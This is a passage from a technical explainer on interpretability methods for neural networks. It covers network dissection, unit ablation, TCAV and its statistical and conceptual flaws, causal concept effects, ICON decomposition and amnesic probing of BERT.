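Some units match no concept because they are dead, meaning they stay at zero on every image. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues found such units in networks trained without batch normalisation (*On the importance of single directions for generalization*, 2018). Dead units are easy to identify because their largest activation is zero, though a unit that stays at zero on the probe dataset might still respond to something in the training data.

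Dead units need to be removed before dissection. If activations cannot go below zero and a unit is active at fewer than 0.5% of positions, its cut-off falls to zero. The mask includes all pixels at or above the cut-off, so it would then cover every pixel. Taken literally, the formula gives such a unit an IoU equal to the concept's share of the pixels, so it would match a dead unit with any colour that covers more than 4% of them.

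Other units are active, but people can't find a description that fits them. In the human ratings of AlexNet that Zhou and colleagues reported in 2017, raters accepted no phrase for about a quarter of the units in the fifth layer. This is a rough estimate of how many units remain unnamed when any English phrase is allowed. It doesn't prove that these units have no meaning, because the raters saw only the image patches that activate each unit most.

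A high score does not make a unit nameable either. Mu and Andreas also examined a language network that judges whether one sentence follows from another. The best formula for one unit requires a noun in the first sentence and the absence of "sleeping", "alone" and "nobody" from the second. The formula's IoU is 0.586, far above anything in their image network, but they marked the unit "unclear".

### Does the network need its unmatched units?

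If unmatched units had no effect on the output, an explanation could omit them and lose little. The usual test is ablation, which means setting a unit's activation to zero and measuring how much the network's performance drops.

Morcos and colleagues removed units from trained networks to test whether those that respond mainly to one class matter more than others. They defined a unit's class selectivity as (μ₁ − μ₂)/(μ₁ + μ₂), where μ₁ is its average activation for the class that activates it most and μ₂ is its average over all other classes. Selectivity is 0 for a unit with no preference and 1 for a unit active for only one class. In a small network that classifies handwritten digits, the correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from removing it was 0.095. In an 11-layer classifier of small photographs it was −0.428, so removing selective units did less harm, mostly because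 of the early layers. Selective units were not more important in a 50-layer ImageNet network either. They concluded that methods built around highly selective units may be misleading.

Class selectivity differs from matching a concept. A lamp unit may be active for bedrooms, hotel rooms and living rooms, and so have low class selectivity despite a clear label. Morcos and colleagues say they did not measure selectivity for features and do not know whether their result extends to it.

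The 2018 study by Zhou and colleagues included concept IoU among its measures. In an AlexNet trained on Places365, removing any single unit reduced overall accuracy by less than one percentage point, but the drops for individual classes were much larger. Removing a unit that detects beds lowered overall accuracy from 50.6% to 50.4%, while accuracy fell by 23% on "youth hostel" and by 15% on "bedroom". For more than half of the units in the fifth layer, removal caused a drop above 10% in at least one class.

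Removing units with a lower concept IoU tended to reduce overall accuracy more, while removing units with a higher IoU tended to cause a larger drop in their worst-hit class. This is the most direct evidence here on unmatched units, and it goes against treating them as unimportant. Unmatched units plausibly contribute a little to many classes, while well-matched units contribute a lot to a few. But the overall effects are tiny, and both relationships are only tendencies.

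A unit's concept scores also partly predict which class it matters to most. Zhou and colleagues trained a classifier on all the scores of each unit in three networks and tested it on units from two others. It picked the right class out of 365 for 38.7% of units. Its input included scores far below 0.04, so a unit without a label can still have useful scores.

Morcos and colleagues found that a unit's selectivity does not predict its importance, and the review *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (2018) asked what does. In Zhou and colleagues' experiments, the total absolute size of a unit's weights, which can be computed without a concept dictionary, was the only measure that predicted the damage from removing the unit, both to overall accuracy and to single classes.

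*Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) argues that ablating one unit at a time can mislead because units are redundant. If five units detect lamps, for example, removing one may change nothing. Zhou and colleagues partly addressed this by removing, one after another, the units whose loss most reduced accuracy on a class. Removing ten of these units cut that class's accuracy by more than 40% on average, whereas removing random units had a negligible effect.

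Ablation also cannot show whether a network had to develop selective units. To test this, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) penalised class selectivity during training. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) recounts that networks did not need class-selective units to perform well, and that the selectivity was sometimes harmful. The same may not hold for concepts, but the result makes it less surprising that a network could work well with many units that have no clear label.

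Mu and Andreas compared each unit's IoU with the network's accuracy on the inputs that activate it. The correlation was positive in the image network (*r* = 0.31) but negative in the language network (*r* = −0.60). Poorly matched units in the language network tended to go with higher accuracy because the units that simple formulas described best relied on shortcuts, such as treating the word "nobody" as a sign of contradiction.

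### Reading the share of unmatched units

The share of unmatched units in a layer is hard to find in published dissections. Bau and colleagues plot the number of detectors and of unique detectors, and the journal version of their paper divides the number of unique detectors by the number of units. That ratio doesn't give the share of unmatched units, because several units often have the same label. In the layer Mu and Andreas studied, each label occurred 2.61 times on average when every unit got its best single concept, so the 512 units had about 196 different labels. Even if all 512 had passed the threshold, leaving none unmatched, the ratio would have been only 38%.

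Newer work tends to report averages, which don't show how many units fall below the old threshold. La Rosa and Gilpin, for example, report an average of 0.070 for the highest activation range, which is above that threshold. Their coverage figures are more informative. With human labels and formulas of up to three concepts, the labelled regions cover only 18.3% of the area where units activate in that range. So most of the typical explained unit's activation area is still unexplained, and matched and unmatched units differ in degree.

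A reported share of unmatched units describes how well one layer's units fit one dictionary under two particular cut-offs. It can be used to compare networks if the dictionary, the cut-offs and preferably the layer widths are the same. It doesn't measure how much of the layer is meaningless or ignored by the network. Bau and colleagues' rotation experiment shows this, since a rotated layer has far fewer detectors but can produce the same outputs.

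Mu and Andreas caution against treating the absence of an explanation as proof that a network does not encode a concept. This warning matters most when people look for bias. An auditor who finds no unit for skin colour in a face classifier has learned only that no single unit matches the available labels. To look further, the auditor could fit a linear classifier for skin colour to the whole layer, since such a classifier can detect a concept spread over many units.

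## How does TCAV measure a class's sensitivity to a concept the user chooses?

Fitting a linear classifier for skin colour shows whether a layer carries information about it, but not whether any class's score depends on that information. In TCAV, Kim and colleagues test for this dependence by counting how many images of a class would get a higher class score if the layer's activations moved slightly along the classifier's direction.

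### From example images to a concept vector

The user collects images that show the concept, such as photographs of striped things, and a set of random images as counterexamples. Neither set has to come from the network's training data. Kim and colleagues took images from Broden for some concepts and used a search engine for others. Thirty images per concept were enough to show that "arms" mattered more to the class "dumbbell" than the other concepts they tried. This agreed with an earlier finding that a picture generated to activate a dumbbell neuron included an arm holding the dumbbell.

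The CAV is again the vector perpendicular to the boundary of a linear classifier that separates the two sets' activations, here scaled to length 1. Several kinds of linear classifier can be used. *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (Wenkmann and Garreau, 2025) reports that the original code defaults to a linear support vector machine, which places the boundary according to the examples closest to it. A simpler option is to subtract the average activations of the random images from those of the concept images.

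Any two sets of images yield a vector, so the user needs some evidence that the vector represents the concept. One check is the classifier's accuracy on images it was not trained on. Kim and colleagues found that colours were easy to separate at every layer, while accuracy for objects and people rose in later layers. They also sorted pictures of stripes by how closely their activations aligned with a CAV for "CEO". Pinstripes came first, presumably because the CEO photographs contained suits and ties. This kind of sorting can expose a bias in the example images.

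### The directional derivative

Recall that *h* turns an image *x* into the activations of the chosen layer. Let *g*ₖ be the rest of the network, which turns those activations into the score for class *k*. This is the raw score, before the network converts its scores into probabilities. If *v* is the CAV, the sensitivity of class *k* to the concept at image *x* is

*S*(*x*) = lim (ε→0) [*g*ₖ(*h*(*x*) + ε*v*) − *g*ₖ(*h*(*x*))] / ε = ∇*g*ₖ(*h*(*x*)) · *v*

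The gradient ∇*g*ₖ lists how fast the class score changes with each activation. Its dot product with the CAV gives how fast the score changes in the concept's direction.

In the invented three-unit layer from earlier, the units respond to pillows, headboards and windows. If the CAV for "bed" is (0.8, 0.6, 0) and the gradient of the bedroom score for one photograph is (0.5, 0.2, −0.3), the sensitivity is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.2 + 0 × (−0.3) = 0.52. A step of 0.01 along the CAV would therefore raise the bedroom score by about 0.0052. For a second photograph with the gradient (−0.4, 0.1, 0.6), the sensitivity is −0.26, so the same step would lower the score.

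The derivative measures how the class score would change if the activations became very slightly more bed-like, so the photograph does not have to contain a bed. It does not measure how much a visible bed contributed to the prediction. *Robust Semantic Interpretability* (2021) instead shifts the activations by a finite amount and recomputes the output, because the later layers are nonlinear and a gradient treats them as linear. If a class score rose at first and then fell as the activations moved further, TCAV would detect only the rise.

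### The TCAV score

Let *X*ₖ be the set of images that belong to class *k*. The TCAV score is the share of them with a positive sensitivity:

TCAV = |{*x* ∈ *X*ₖ : *S*(*x*) > 0}| / |*X*ₖ|

Suppose five zebra images have sensitivities to "striped" of 0.8, 0.3, 0.1, 0.02 and −0.4. Four of the five are positive, so the TCAV score is 0.8. If the four positive values were a hundred times smaller, the TCAV score would still be 0.8, although the average sensitivity would fall from 0.16 to −0.08. A TCAV score of 0.8 therefore means that the concept raises the class score for most images, but not necessarily by much, and a concept with a TCAV score of 0.9 may matter less than one with 0.7.

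One reason to count signs is that a derivative's sign doesn't change with the scale of the layer's activations. Its size does, which makes raw values from different layers hard to compare. Kim and colleagues liked that the score is easy to interpret, but noted that a different measure could account for magnitude. *CEBaB* (2022), a study of how real-world concepts affect language models, used the raw derivative instead.

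Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026), in *α-TCAV*, object that the count jumps at zero. An image with a sensitivity of 0.0001 counts fully and one with −0.0001 not at all, although error in estimating the CAV could easily flip the sign. They replace the yes-or-no count with Φ(*S*/τ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and τ is the standard deviation of the error in *S*. If τ were 0.1 for all five zebra images, they would count as 1.00, 1.00, 0.84, 0.58 and 0.00, and the score would be 0.68. With the hundredfold smaller positive values, the score would fall to 0.41. Under the paper's assumptions, which include normally distributed errors, the value for each image is the probability that its true sensitivity is positive.

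Two values of the original score are easy to misread. A score near 0.5 usually suggests that the concept has no consistent effect, but it also results if the concept strongly supports the class in half of the images and strongly counts against it in the other half. The score also counts only positive sensitivities, so it treats a sensitivity of exactly zero like a negative one. As Schnoor and colleagues point out, a class that does not respond to a concept could therefore get a score of 0, which looks like a strong negative influence.

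### Layers where the score can only be 0 or 1

In many image classifiers, the last step is a weighted sum of the final layer's activations, *g*ₖ(*z*) = *w* · *z* + *b*. Its gradient is *w* for every image, so the sensitivity is always *w* · *v*. Either all images of the class have a positive sensitivity or none do, so the TCAV score is exactly 1 or 0. Aslam, Chattha and colleagues (2026) prove this in *E-TCAV* and note that it usually applies to the average-pooling layer of networks such as ResNet and Inception. Average pooling is also linear, so the same is true of the convolutional output just before it, if no nonlinear step comes between them.

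Researchers usually average the scores of many CAVs, which can hide the problem. If 450 of 500 CAVs give a score of 1 at such a layer and 50 give 0, the average is 0.9. The 0.9 is the share of CAVs that scored 1, but it can be mistaken for a share of the zebras.

Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Explainability*, don't compute TCAV scores at layers with no nonlinear step after them. Aslam and colleagues instead use such layers to save computation, since a single product *w* · *v* replaces a gradient calculation for every image, and propose the last layer as a stand-in for those shortly before it. They measure agreement between two layers as 1 minus the average difference in their scores. With CAVs computed from differences of averages, agreement was mostly above 0.75 for the last few layers of their image classifiers, but individual values were as low as 0.20. The last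 layer therefore seems too unreliable a stand-in for studying a particular earlier layer.

### Testing the score against chance

A CAV trained on a random set of images in place of a concept set would also produce a TCAV score, and it could be high by luck. Kim and colleagues guard against this by training many CAVs, typically 500, each against a different batch of random images. A concept that matters should give similar scores every time. They run a two-sided t-test of the hypothesis that the average score is 0.5, with

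*t* = (average score − 0.5) / (*s* / √500)

where *s* is the standard deviation of the 500 scores. They also apply a Bonferroni correction for two tests, which halves the p-value a result must reach, and they report only the CAVs that pass.

In one layer of GoogLeNet, the concept "dotted" got a high score for zebras but failed the test. "Striped" was still the most important of the concepts whose CAVs passed.

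The test protects against scores that depend on which random images were drawn. It cannot detect a fault in the concept images because every run uses the same ones, as Nicolson and colleagues explain. With Freiesleben's basketball pictures, all 500 CAVs could point towards "orange" and still pass the test.

Statistical significance is also a poor measure of effect size. Suppose the 500 scores average 0.53 with a standard deviation of 0.2. Then *t* is 3.35 and the p-value is about 0.001, even though the concept raises the class score for barely more than half of the images. With ten runs, the same average would be far from significant. It is better to report the average score and its spread than only to mark the result as significant.

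Correcting for only two tests is also lenient given how people use the method. An analyst who tries 20 concepts at 10 layers runs 200 tests. At a threshold of 0.025, about five would pass by chance if no concept had any effect.

Later users have changed the test. Nicolson and colleagues train 30 CAVs per concept and compare their scores with those of CAVs trained only on random images, instead of assuming a baseline of 0.5, though they have found that the measured baseline is often very close to 0.5. Madsen, Lehn-Schiøler and colleagues (2023), in *Concept-Based Explainability for an EEG Transformer Model*, applied TCAV to a network that classifies recordings of the brain's electrical activity. Their scores clearly violated the t-test's assumption of a normal distribution, so they used a rank-based test. As a sanity check, they also treated recordings of the class itself as a concept. For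 the class "left fist movement", left-fist recordings gave significantly high scores and right-fist recordings significantly low ones.

Wenkmann and Garreau prove that the variance of a CAV falls roughly in proportion to 1/*N*, where *N* is the number of random images, but the variance of the TCAV score need not fall with it. For a concept with almost no influence, the sensitivity stays close to zero and its sign keeps changing from one run to the next. The two authors also find that averaging the score over runs reduces its variance in inverse proportion to the number of runs. Schnoor and colleagues prefer to train a single CAV on all the images and smooth the count.

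The choice of classifier can also determine whether a concept's score is significant. Aslam and colleagues trained networks to tell blond from other hair in photographs of celebrities, in which over 99% of blond people wear no necktie. In a late layer of one network, the concept "necktie" got an average score of 0.45 for the class "not blond" with support vector machines, which was not significant, and 1.00 in every run with differences of averages. The second result fits the correlation in the data, but stable scores don't prove that a CAV is correct, since a vector could point just as consistently at suits or shirt collars. The choice of random images also matters. *Concept activation vectors* (2025) calls it "rather arbitrary" and describes attacks that drive the score towards 0 or 1.

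### Comparing related concepts

CAVs for similar concepts, such as brown hair and black hair, often point in similar directions, so both may get a high score for the same class. To distinguish them, Kim and colleagues train a relative CAV, whose classifier separates one concept's images from the other's instead of from random images. For three textures, they train the classifier on striped images against a combined set of dotted and meshed images, and do the same for the other two textures.

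A relative CAV compares one concept with others. If the zebra score rises along the vector for "striped" against "dotted or meshed", stripes favour "zebra" more than those two textures do. This doesn't show that stripes favour "zebra" more than a plain surface does, because plain surfaces were not part of the comparison. With only two concepts, reversing the comparison reverses the vector. Unless some sensitivities are exactly zero, the two TCAV scores then add up to 1, so a high score for one concept and a low score for the other are the same finding.

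### What the method found in two image classifiers

Kim and colleagues used relative CAVs to study the image classifiers GoogLeNet and Inception V3. Some results matched common sense, such as the importance of "red" for fire engines, "striped" for zebras and "Siberian husky" for dogsleds. Others pointed to biases in the training data. "Female" was highly relevant to the class "apron", and the class "ping-pong ball" was sensitive to a particular race. Stock and Cisse had already noticed the ping-pong ball association by inspecting examples, and TCAV quantified it.

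The common-sense results are weak evidence for the method, because people tend to accept explanations they expected. A CAV for "striped" that had partly picked up "animal hide" would also have scored well for zebras. The biases are more informative, since nobody labelled the training images by gender or race, but they were measured only relative to the alternatives compared.

Kim and colleagues also observed that race had a stronger influence in layers near the output, whereas textures already mattered in earlier layers. They took this as a sign of where concepts affect the prediction most directly. However, part of the pattern could come from how the scores are calculated. If the class score depends linearly on the last layers, each CAV's score there is 0 or 1, and averages of such scores tend to be more extreme.

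In a small extra experiment, Kim et al. altered a noise image and a non-zebra photograph until the network classified both as zebras. The TCAV scores for these images were distributed differently from those for real zebras. The researchers suggest that unusual scores could flag manipulated inputs, but don't claim to have built a defence.

### A test with a known answer

An explanation of a network is hard to validate when nobody knows what the network relies on, so Kim and colleagues built a case in which they could estimate this. They took photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers and wrote a caption at the bottom of each. They then trained four networks, each with a different probability, from 0 to 100%, that a random word such as "rabbit" replaced the correct caption. A network could learn to classify the images by the object, the caption, or both.

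To find out whether each network had learned to use the object or the caption, they tested it on photographs without captions. If accuracy stayed high, the network had learned to use the object. They then computed TCAV scores for an image concept and a caption concept. The examples for the image concept were pictures of the class, and those for the caption concept were captions with all other pixels shuffled.

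For cabs, the networks classified well without captions at every noise level, and the image concept scored higher than the caption concept. For cucumbers, both accuracy without captions and the image concept's TCAV score rose as the captions became less reliable. Kim and colleagues describe the match between TCAV scores and accuracy without captions as close, but they don't give a measure of the error.

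This is good evidence that TCAV can track a large difference in what a network relies on, but it covers only three classes, four networks and two concepts, and the published comparison shows only cabs and cucumbers. The two concepts are also unusually easy to tell apart, because one is a line of text in a fixed place and the other is an object. Concepts such as "striped" and "four-legged" occur in the same photographs. Nicolson and colleagues later found, on synthetic images, that such overlap can give a high score to a concept the network probably ignores.

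The known answer is an approximation. A network that is accurate without captions might still use a caption when there is one, and poor accuracy without captions could be partly because the network had never seen an image without one.

### Did heat maps give the right answer?

Kim and colleagues used the same networks to test whether people could tell from heat maps which concept mattered more. They recruited 50 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, and each judged one network, trained with either 0% or 100% random captions. Each person did six tasks, one for each combination of the three classes and two heat map methods. In each task they saw four images with their heat maps, rated the importance of the image and of the caption on a 10-point scale, and said how confident they were.

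People using the heat maps correctly identified the more important concept 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In more than half of the conditions, they either saw no significant difference between the two concepts or picked the wrong one. They were very confident about as often when they were wrong as when they were right. Whenever one of the two heat map methods led people to the correct concept, the other did not.

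The result counts against heat maps in this task, but the study didn't compare them directly with TCAV. Participants didn't see TCAV scores, so the study doesn't show how well people would have understood them. The task also suited TCAV, because Kim and colleagues had already chosen the two relevant concepts and supplied examples of both. Someone who hadn't thought of captions would have had no reason to test for them, whereas a heat map can at least draw attention to that part of the picture.

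### Where a medical model parted from the doctor

The last experiment concerned diabetic retinopathy, a treatable eye disease that can cause blindness. The network grades photographs of the retina from 0 (no disease) to 4 (most severe). Doctors grade by looking for signs such as microaneurysms or scars from laser treatment. Kim and colleagues used these signs as concepts and discussed the results with a medical expert.

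For grade 4, the signs that doctors associate with that grade had high TCAV scores, and an unrelated sign had a low one. For grade 1, the typical microaneurysms had high scores, but so did a type of aneurysm that doctors associate with grade 2. This is consistent with the model's known tendency to grade mild cases as moderate. The doctor said she would like to tell the model to give the grade 2 aneurysm less weight when predicting grade 1.

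This is the most practical use of TCAV in the paper, because the concepts came from the people who would use the model and the disagreement suggested a possible cause of real errors. That cause remains a hypothesis, since the paper doesn't describe any attempt to reduce the model's reliance on the sign and check whether the mistaken grades became less common.

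## Does a network use every concept that can be detected in it?

In Kim and colleagues' retinopathy study, the score for grade 1 rose along the direction for a sign that doctors associate with grade 2. That doesn't establish that adding the sign to a photograph, and changing nothing else, would change the predicted grade. Three claims about a concept are easy to confuse:

- A classifier can read the concept from a layer's activations.
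- The class score changes when the activations move along the direction that the classifier found.
- The class score changes when the concept changes and nothing else does.

A linear probe tests whether a classifier can read a concept from the network's activations, and TCAV tests how sensitive the class score is to the direction fitted for that concept. But saying that a network uses a concept normally means that changing the concept alone would change the output. Testing this requires an intervention, in which researchers alter the input or the activations and recompute the output.

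### Two layers that mislead TCAV

Suppose a layer has one unit for hooves and one for stripes, and the class score is the hoof unit's activation, *g*(*z*) = *z*₁. An analyst collects pictures for "striped" that all show zebras, so each produces the activations (1, 1). The random pictures show neither hooves nor stripes and produce (0, 0).

A support vector machine places its boundary halfway between the two points, so the CAV is (1, 1)/√2, or about (0.71, 0.71). The gradient of the class score is (1, 0). The sensitivity is therefore 0.71 for every image, and the TCAV score is 1. Yet stripes have no effect on the class score. Painting stripes on a horse would move the activations from (1, 0) to (1, 1) and leave the class score at 1.

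Adding pictures of striped curtains, which give (0, 1), helps because the support vector machine's CAV becomes (0, 1) and the sensitivity drops to 0. A CAV computed as a difference of averages would still point partly towards hooves, since half of the striped pictures have hooves and none of the random ones do.

In another layer, the problem comes from the classifier rather than the example pictures. Let *c* be 1 if the concept is present and 0 if not, and let *n* be something unrelated that varies between pictures, such as brightness. The first unit's activation is *c* + *n*, and the second unit's is *n*. The class score is the second unit's activation, so the concept again has no effect on the score.

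Pictures without the concept lie on the line *z*₁ = *z*₂, and pictures with it lie on the parallel line *z*₁ = *z*₂ + 1. If brightness varies enough, the boundary with the widest margin runs parallel to both lines, and its normal is (1, −1)/√2. This classifier makes no errors, because subtracting the second unit from the first cancels the brightness and leaves *c*. The gradient of the class score is (0, 1), so the sensitivity is −0.71 for every picture. The TCAV score is therefore 0, which an analyst would read as a strong negative influence. But when the concept appears in a picture, the activations move along (1, 0), and the sensitivity in that direction is 0.

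### Filters and patterns

Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, attribute this second kind of error to confusing a filter with a pattern, a distinction known from brain imaging. The weights of a linear classifier are a filter, which extracts a signal from the data. The pattern is how the data change when the signal is present. Kim and colleagues' method uses the filter as the CAV, but TCAV is meant to measure the effect of moving towards a concept, which depends on the pattern.

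The two vectors solve different regression problems. If *a* is a picture's activations and *t* its concept label, then

filter: minimise Σ (*t* − *h* · *a* − *b*)² + λ‖*h*‖²

pattern: minimise Σ ‖*a* − *t* *h* − *b*‖²

The filter predicts the label from the activations, here with a penalty λ that keeps the weights small, while the pattern predicts the activations from the label. The pattern equals the covariance of *a* and *t* divided by the variance of *t*. For yes-or-no labels, this is proportional to the difference between the two groups' average activations. In the brightness example, the brightness averages out, so the pattern is (1, 0), which is correct. In the original zebra example, the pattern is (1, 1), which is as wrong as the filter.

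Pahde and colleagues first tested the filter and the pattern in two dimensions, with a classifier built to be insensitive to the concept. As they rotated the direction of the unrelated variation, the sensitivity measured with the filter changed, while the sensitivity measured with the pattern stayed at 0. They then built image collections in which they could add or remove a concept. They put timestamps on 1% of the melanoma pictures in a skin cancer collection, brightened 20% of one class of hand X-rays, and generated cartoon birds of ten classes, each defined by a single body part. They found the concept's true direction by comparing a picture's activations with and without the concept. In all 13 convolutional layers of a VGG16 classifier, patterns were closer to this direction than filters were, but filters were better at telling which pictures had the concept.

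The birds made it possible to test TCAV itself, because a network can recognise each class only by its defining part. The researchers rated each type of CAV by how far its TCAV scores were from 0.5. Pattern CAVs got the best possible result on three network types, while filter CAVs did so only on ResNet18. Any extreme score does well on this measure, even one with the wrong sign, and every CAV gets extreme scores at a layer followed only by linear steps. That may be why all the methods did perfectly on ResNet18.

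A more practical test is to make a model rely less on a concept, much as the doctor in Kim and colleagues' study wanted to do with a sign. Pahde and colleagues retrained classifiers with a penalty on sensitivity to the timestamp CAV. On test pictures that all had a timestamp added, the correction raised ResNet18's accuracy from 54% to 73% with the pattern CAV and to at most 60% with filter CAVs. But the pattern CAV also lowered accuracy on pictures without timestamps from 84% to 76%, so the penalty probably removed some useful information too.

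### Changing the concept in the input

Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, defined the quantity that the zebra example calls for. Been Kim was among them. For a classifier *f*, an image *I* and a concept *C*,

CaCE = E[*f*(*I*) | do(*C* = 1)] − E[*f*(*I*) | do(*C* = 0)]

Here E is an average over images, and "do" means setting the concept's value and leaving everything else alone. Without "do", the formula would compare images that happen to have the concept with images that don't, and these could differ in many other ways.

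Their simplest test uses drawings of a single bar. The network has to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones, and the concept is the bar's colour, red or green. Since a program draws the bars, the researchers could redraw each test image in the other colour and average the change in the output to get the causal effect of colour. When colour and orientation were unrelated, this effect was 0 and TCAV also gave colour no importance. They then made 90% of the horizontal bars red and 90% of the vertical bars green. The trained network's predictions still didn't depend on colour, but the TCAV score for colour was 1.0.

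The researchers repeated the comparison with an object pasted into photographs of bathrooms and showers, and with blond hair in photographs of celebrities whom a network had to classify as women or men.

| Task and concept | How often the concept occurs in each class | Causal effect | TCAV score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bars, red | 60% and 40% | 0.00 | 0.76 |
| Bars, red | 99% and 1% | 0.58 | 1.00 |
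| Bathroom or shower, pasted object | 60% and 40% | 0.13 | 0.72 |
| Bathroom or shower, pasted object | 99% and 1% | 0.69 | 1.00 |
| Woman or man, blond hair | 60% and 40% | 0.05 | 0.76 |
| Woman or man, blond hair | 99% and 1% | 0.52 | 1.00 |

(For hair, the effect is an estimate from images that another network edited.)

Goyal and colleagues conclude that TCAV overestimates the effect of concepts that are correlated with the class, but the two columns measure different things. The causal effect is an average change in the output, while the TCAV score is a share of images, so a small but consistent influence should produce a small causal effect and a high TCAV score. The better evidence against TCAV is the bars with a causal effect of 0, though these also have another possible explanation. The causal effect uses the classifier's output probability, while Kim and colleagues' TCAV uses the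 raw score. If the classifier is nearly certain about every bar, colour could shift the raw score a little without visibly changing the probability.

Nobody can redraw most photographs with only one concept changed, so the researchers trained a generative model that draws an image for a given class and concept value, and compared pairs of its images. In the bathroom test, the estimates came within 0.07 of the true effect, while a version that started from real photographs was off by as much as 0.35. But a generative model can learn the correlation it is supposed to break, for example by drawing a car whenever it draws a bicycle.

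Text is easier to edit. For *CEBaB*, crowdworkers rewrote 2,299 restaurant reviews, changing one aspect at a time, such as food quality, and keeping the rest the same. This produced 15,089 texts in total, and for 99% of the edits, a majority of five other workers agreed that the intended change had been made. Comparing a language model's predictions before and after an edit directly measures the effect of a concept on the model. Changing the food from bad to good raised the rating predicted by BERT, a 2018 language model, by 1.90 stars on average, and people's ratings by 1.84. For service, BERT's rating rose by 1.42 stars and people's by only 0.98, so the model gave service more weight than the raters did.

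CEBaB then tested how well several explanation methods, including TCAV, could predict the change in the model's output for each edit. Most did worse than a simple baseline, which finds another real review with the desired ratings for food, service and so on, and uses the model's output for that review. TCAV was at a disadvantage because its vector doesn't include which value the concept changes from or to. The result is therefore stronger evidence against using TCAV to predict single outputs than against using it for whole classes.

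### Correlated concepts and ICON decomposition

Auditors of medical models can rarely edit a scan to change a patient's income or sex. *ICON decomposition* (Rane, Simnacher and colleagues, 2026) instead tries to separate correlated concepts statistically. It measures how much of the variance in a layer's activations each concept explains, given all the other listed concepts and the outcome the model predicts.

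The method finds a weighted mixture of the concepts and outcome and a weighted mixture of the units that vary together as strongly as possible. It subtracts these and repeats. It then divides the variance that each pair of mixtures explains among the original concepts. If two concepts overlap, the one with the larger weight in the mixture gets the shared part. Variance that no concept explains remains a separate share, so an auditor can see how much the dictionary leaves out.

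Researchers trained a skin cancer classifier on pictures without a certain microscope artefact, so the network couldn't have learned to rely on it. They then audited the network on pictures where the artefact was common in melanomas. As they raised the artefact's correlation with melanoma from 0.30 to 0.94, its share of the total importance reached up to 12% when measured with a linear probe, but stayed below 1% in the last two layers when measured with ICON. Filter and pattern CAVs also wrongly flagged it. When the researchers trained networks on data where the artefact did signal melanoma, ICON's figure in the output rose to as much as 43%. The artefact was also present in the early layers of the clean network, but had almost disappeared by the fourth layer before the output.

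Using simulated images, Rane and colleagues could compute each concept's true share of a layer's variance. They measured error on a scale from 0 (exact) to 1. ICON's error was 0.34 and 0.22 in the two layers before the output, compared with 0.52 and 0.39 for the best of seven other methods. At the output itself, an ordinary regression method was slightly better.

They also audited two networks that analyze brain scans. According to ICON, a network that distinguished binge drinkers from others with 60.0% accuracy relied mainly on the participants' sex. When they retrained it on data in which sex and drinking were unrelated, its accuracy fell to 53.3%, close to guessing. For a network that predicts age, a probe ranked employment status and sex highly, but ICON attributed 77% of the output's variance to age itself and less than 1% to the other concepts. Two further tests found no evidence that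 the network used employment status or sex.

These checks make ICON's results credible, but the method is purely observational. If stripes and hooves always occur together, no statistical method can determine which one the network uses, and ICON assigns the shared variance to the concept with the larger weight. This rule reduces false alarms but understates a weaker concept that the network does use. Rane and colleagues recommend following up ICON's findings with targeted tests.

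### Switching units off

Bau and colleagues (2020) tested whether labelled units matter by setting unit activations to zero in the scene classifier with 365 categories. For each category, they ranked the 512 units of the last convolutional layer by how much removing that unit alone reduced accuracy. The four most important units for "ski resort" were labelled as detectors of snow, mountains, houses and trees. Removing these four lowered accuracy at telling ski resorts from other scenes from 81.4% to 64.0% (guessing gives 50%). Removing the top 20 lowered it to 53.5%, but lowered accuracy over all 365 categories only from 53.3% to 52.6%. When they instead removed the other 492 units, ski resort accuracy was 77.7%.

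Results were similar for the other categories. Removing the 20 most important units for a category lowered its accuracy to 53.0% on average. Bau and colleagues ranked the units on training images and measured the loss of accuracy on different ones, so the result doesn't come from picking units that happened to matter for the test images.

This is strong evidence that the network relies on a few units for each category, but weaker evidence that it relies on the concepts used to label them. This is because a unit labeled "tree" usually has a low IoU with that concept, and removing the unit also removes its responses to anything else.

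Bau and colleagues avoided part of this problem by studying a network that generates pictures of churches, where they could see what disappeared. They switched off the 20 units that best matched trees and generated 10,000 pictures. The area covered by trees fell by 53.3%. Buildings looked much the same, and walls and windows appeared where trees had hidden them. Almost half of the tree area remained, which suggests that other units can also draw trees. Similarly, a network trained on kitchens often drew windows without activating its window unit. In the church network, forcing 20 door units to high activations added doors to buildings, mostly where there had been windows, but almost never in the sky or on a tree. The effect of the door units therefore depends on what the rest of the network has drawn at that place.

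### Removing a concept from a language model

*Probing the Probing Paradigm* (Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy, 2020) examines the same question for linear probes in language research. The researchers trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only pairs in which both sentences were in the past tense. Tense never varied, so it could not help with the task. Yet a probe recovered tense from the networks' activations with up to 83% accuracy, about the same as for networks trained on mixed tenses. Most of this information came from word representations pretrained on other text. When the networks started from random word representations instead, the probe's accuracy for one network dropped from 82% to 61%; guessing would give 50%.

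In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) removed properties from BERT's activations and measured how well it still predicted words. For each property, they trained a linear classifier, deleted the directions it used, and repeated this on what was left until no classifier did better than always guessing the most common label. As a control, they deleted the same number of random directions.

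| Property | Probe accuracy | Word prediction before removal | After removal | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (12 types) | 92.3% | 94.1% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Names of people, places etc. | 93.5% | 94.0% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 94.0% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 94.0% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

BERT's last layer therefore contains phrase boundaries that word prediction doesn't need at that point, though earlier layers may already have used them. The table covers words that BERT could see in the input. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word to be predicted, as in BERT's training, removing phrase ends lowered accuracy by 1.5 percentage points, while removing random directions lowered it by 0.4. The network may use phrase boundaries a little in that setting.

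Across six properties, probe accuracy was unrelated to the damage caused by removing the property. Six cases are too few to show that the two are unrelated in general, but the phrase boundaries alone show that high probe accuracy doesn't guarantee that the network uses a property. For some properties, the size of the deletion also makes the damage hard to interpret. To erase grammatical relations, the researchers had to delete 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions, which left 7.1% accuracy, while deleting the same number at random left 12.3%.

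### Adding a concept to a multimodal model

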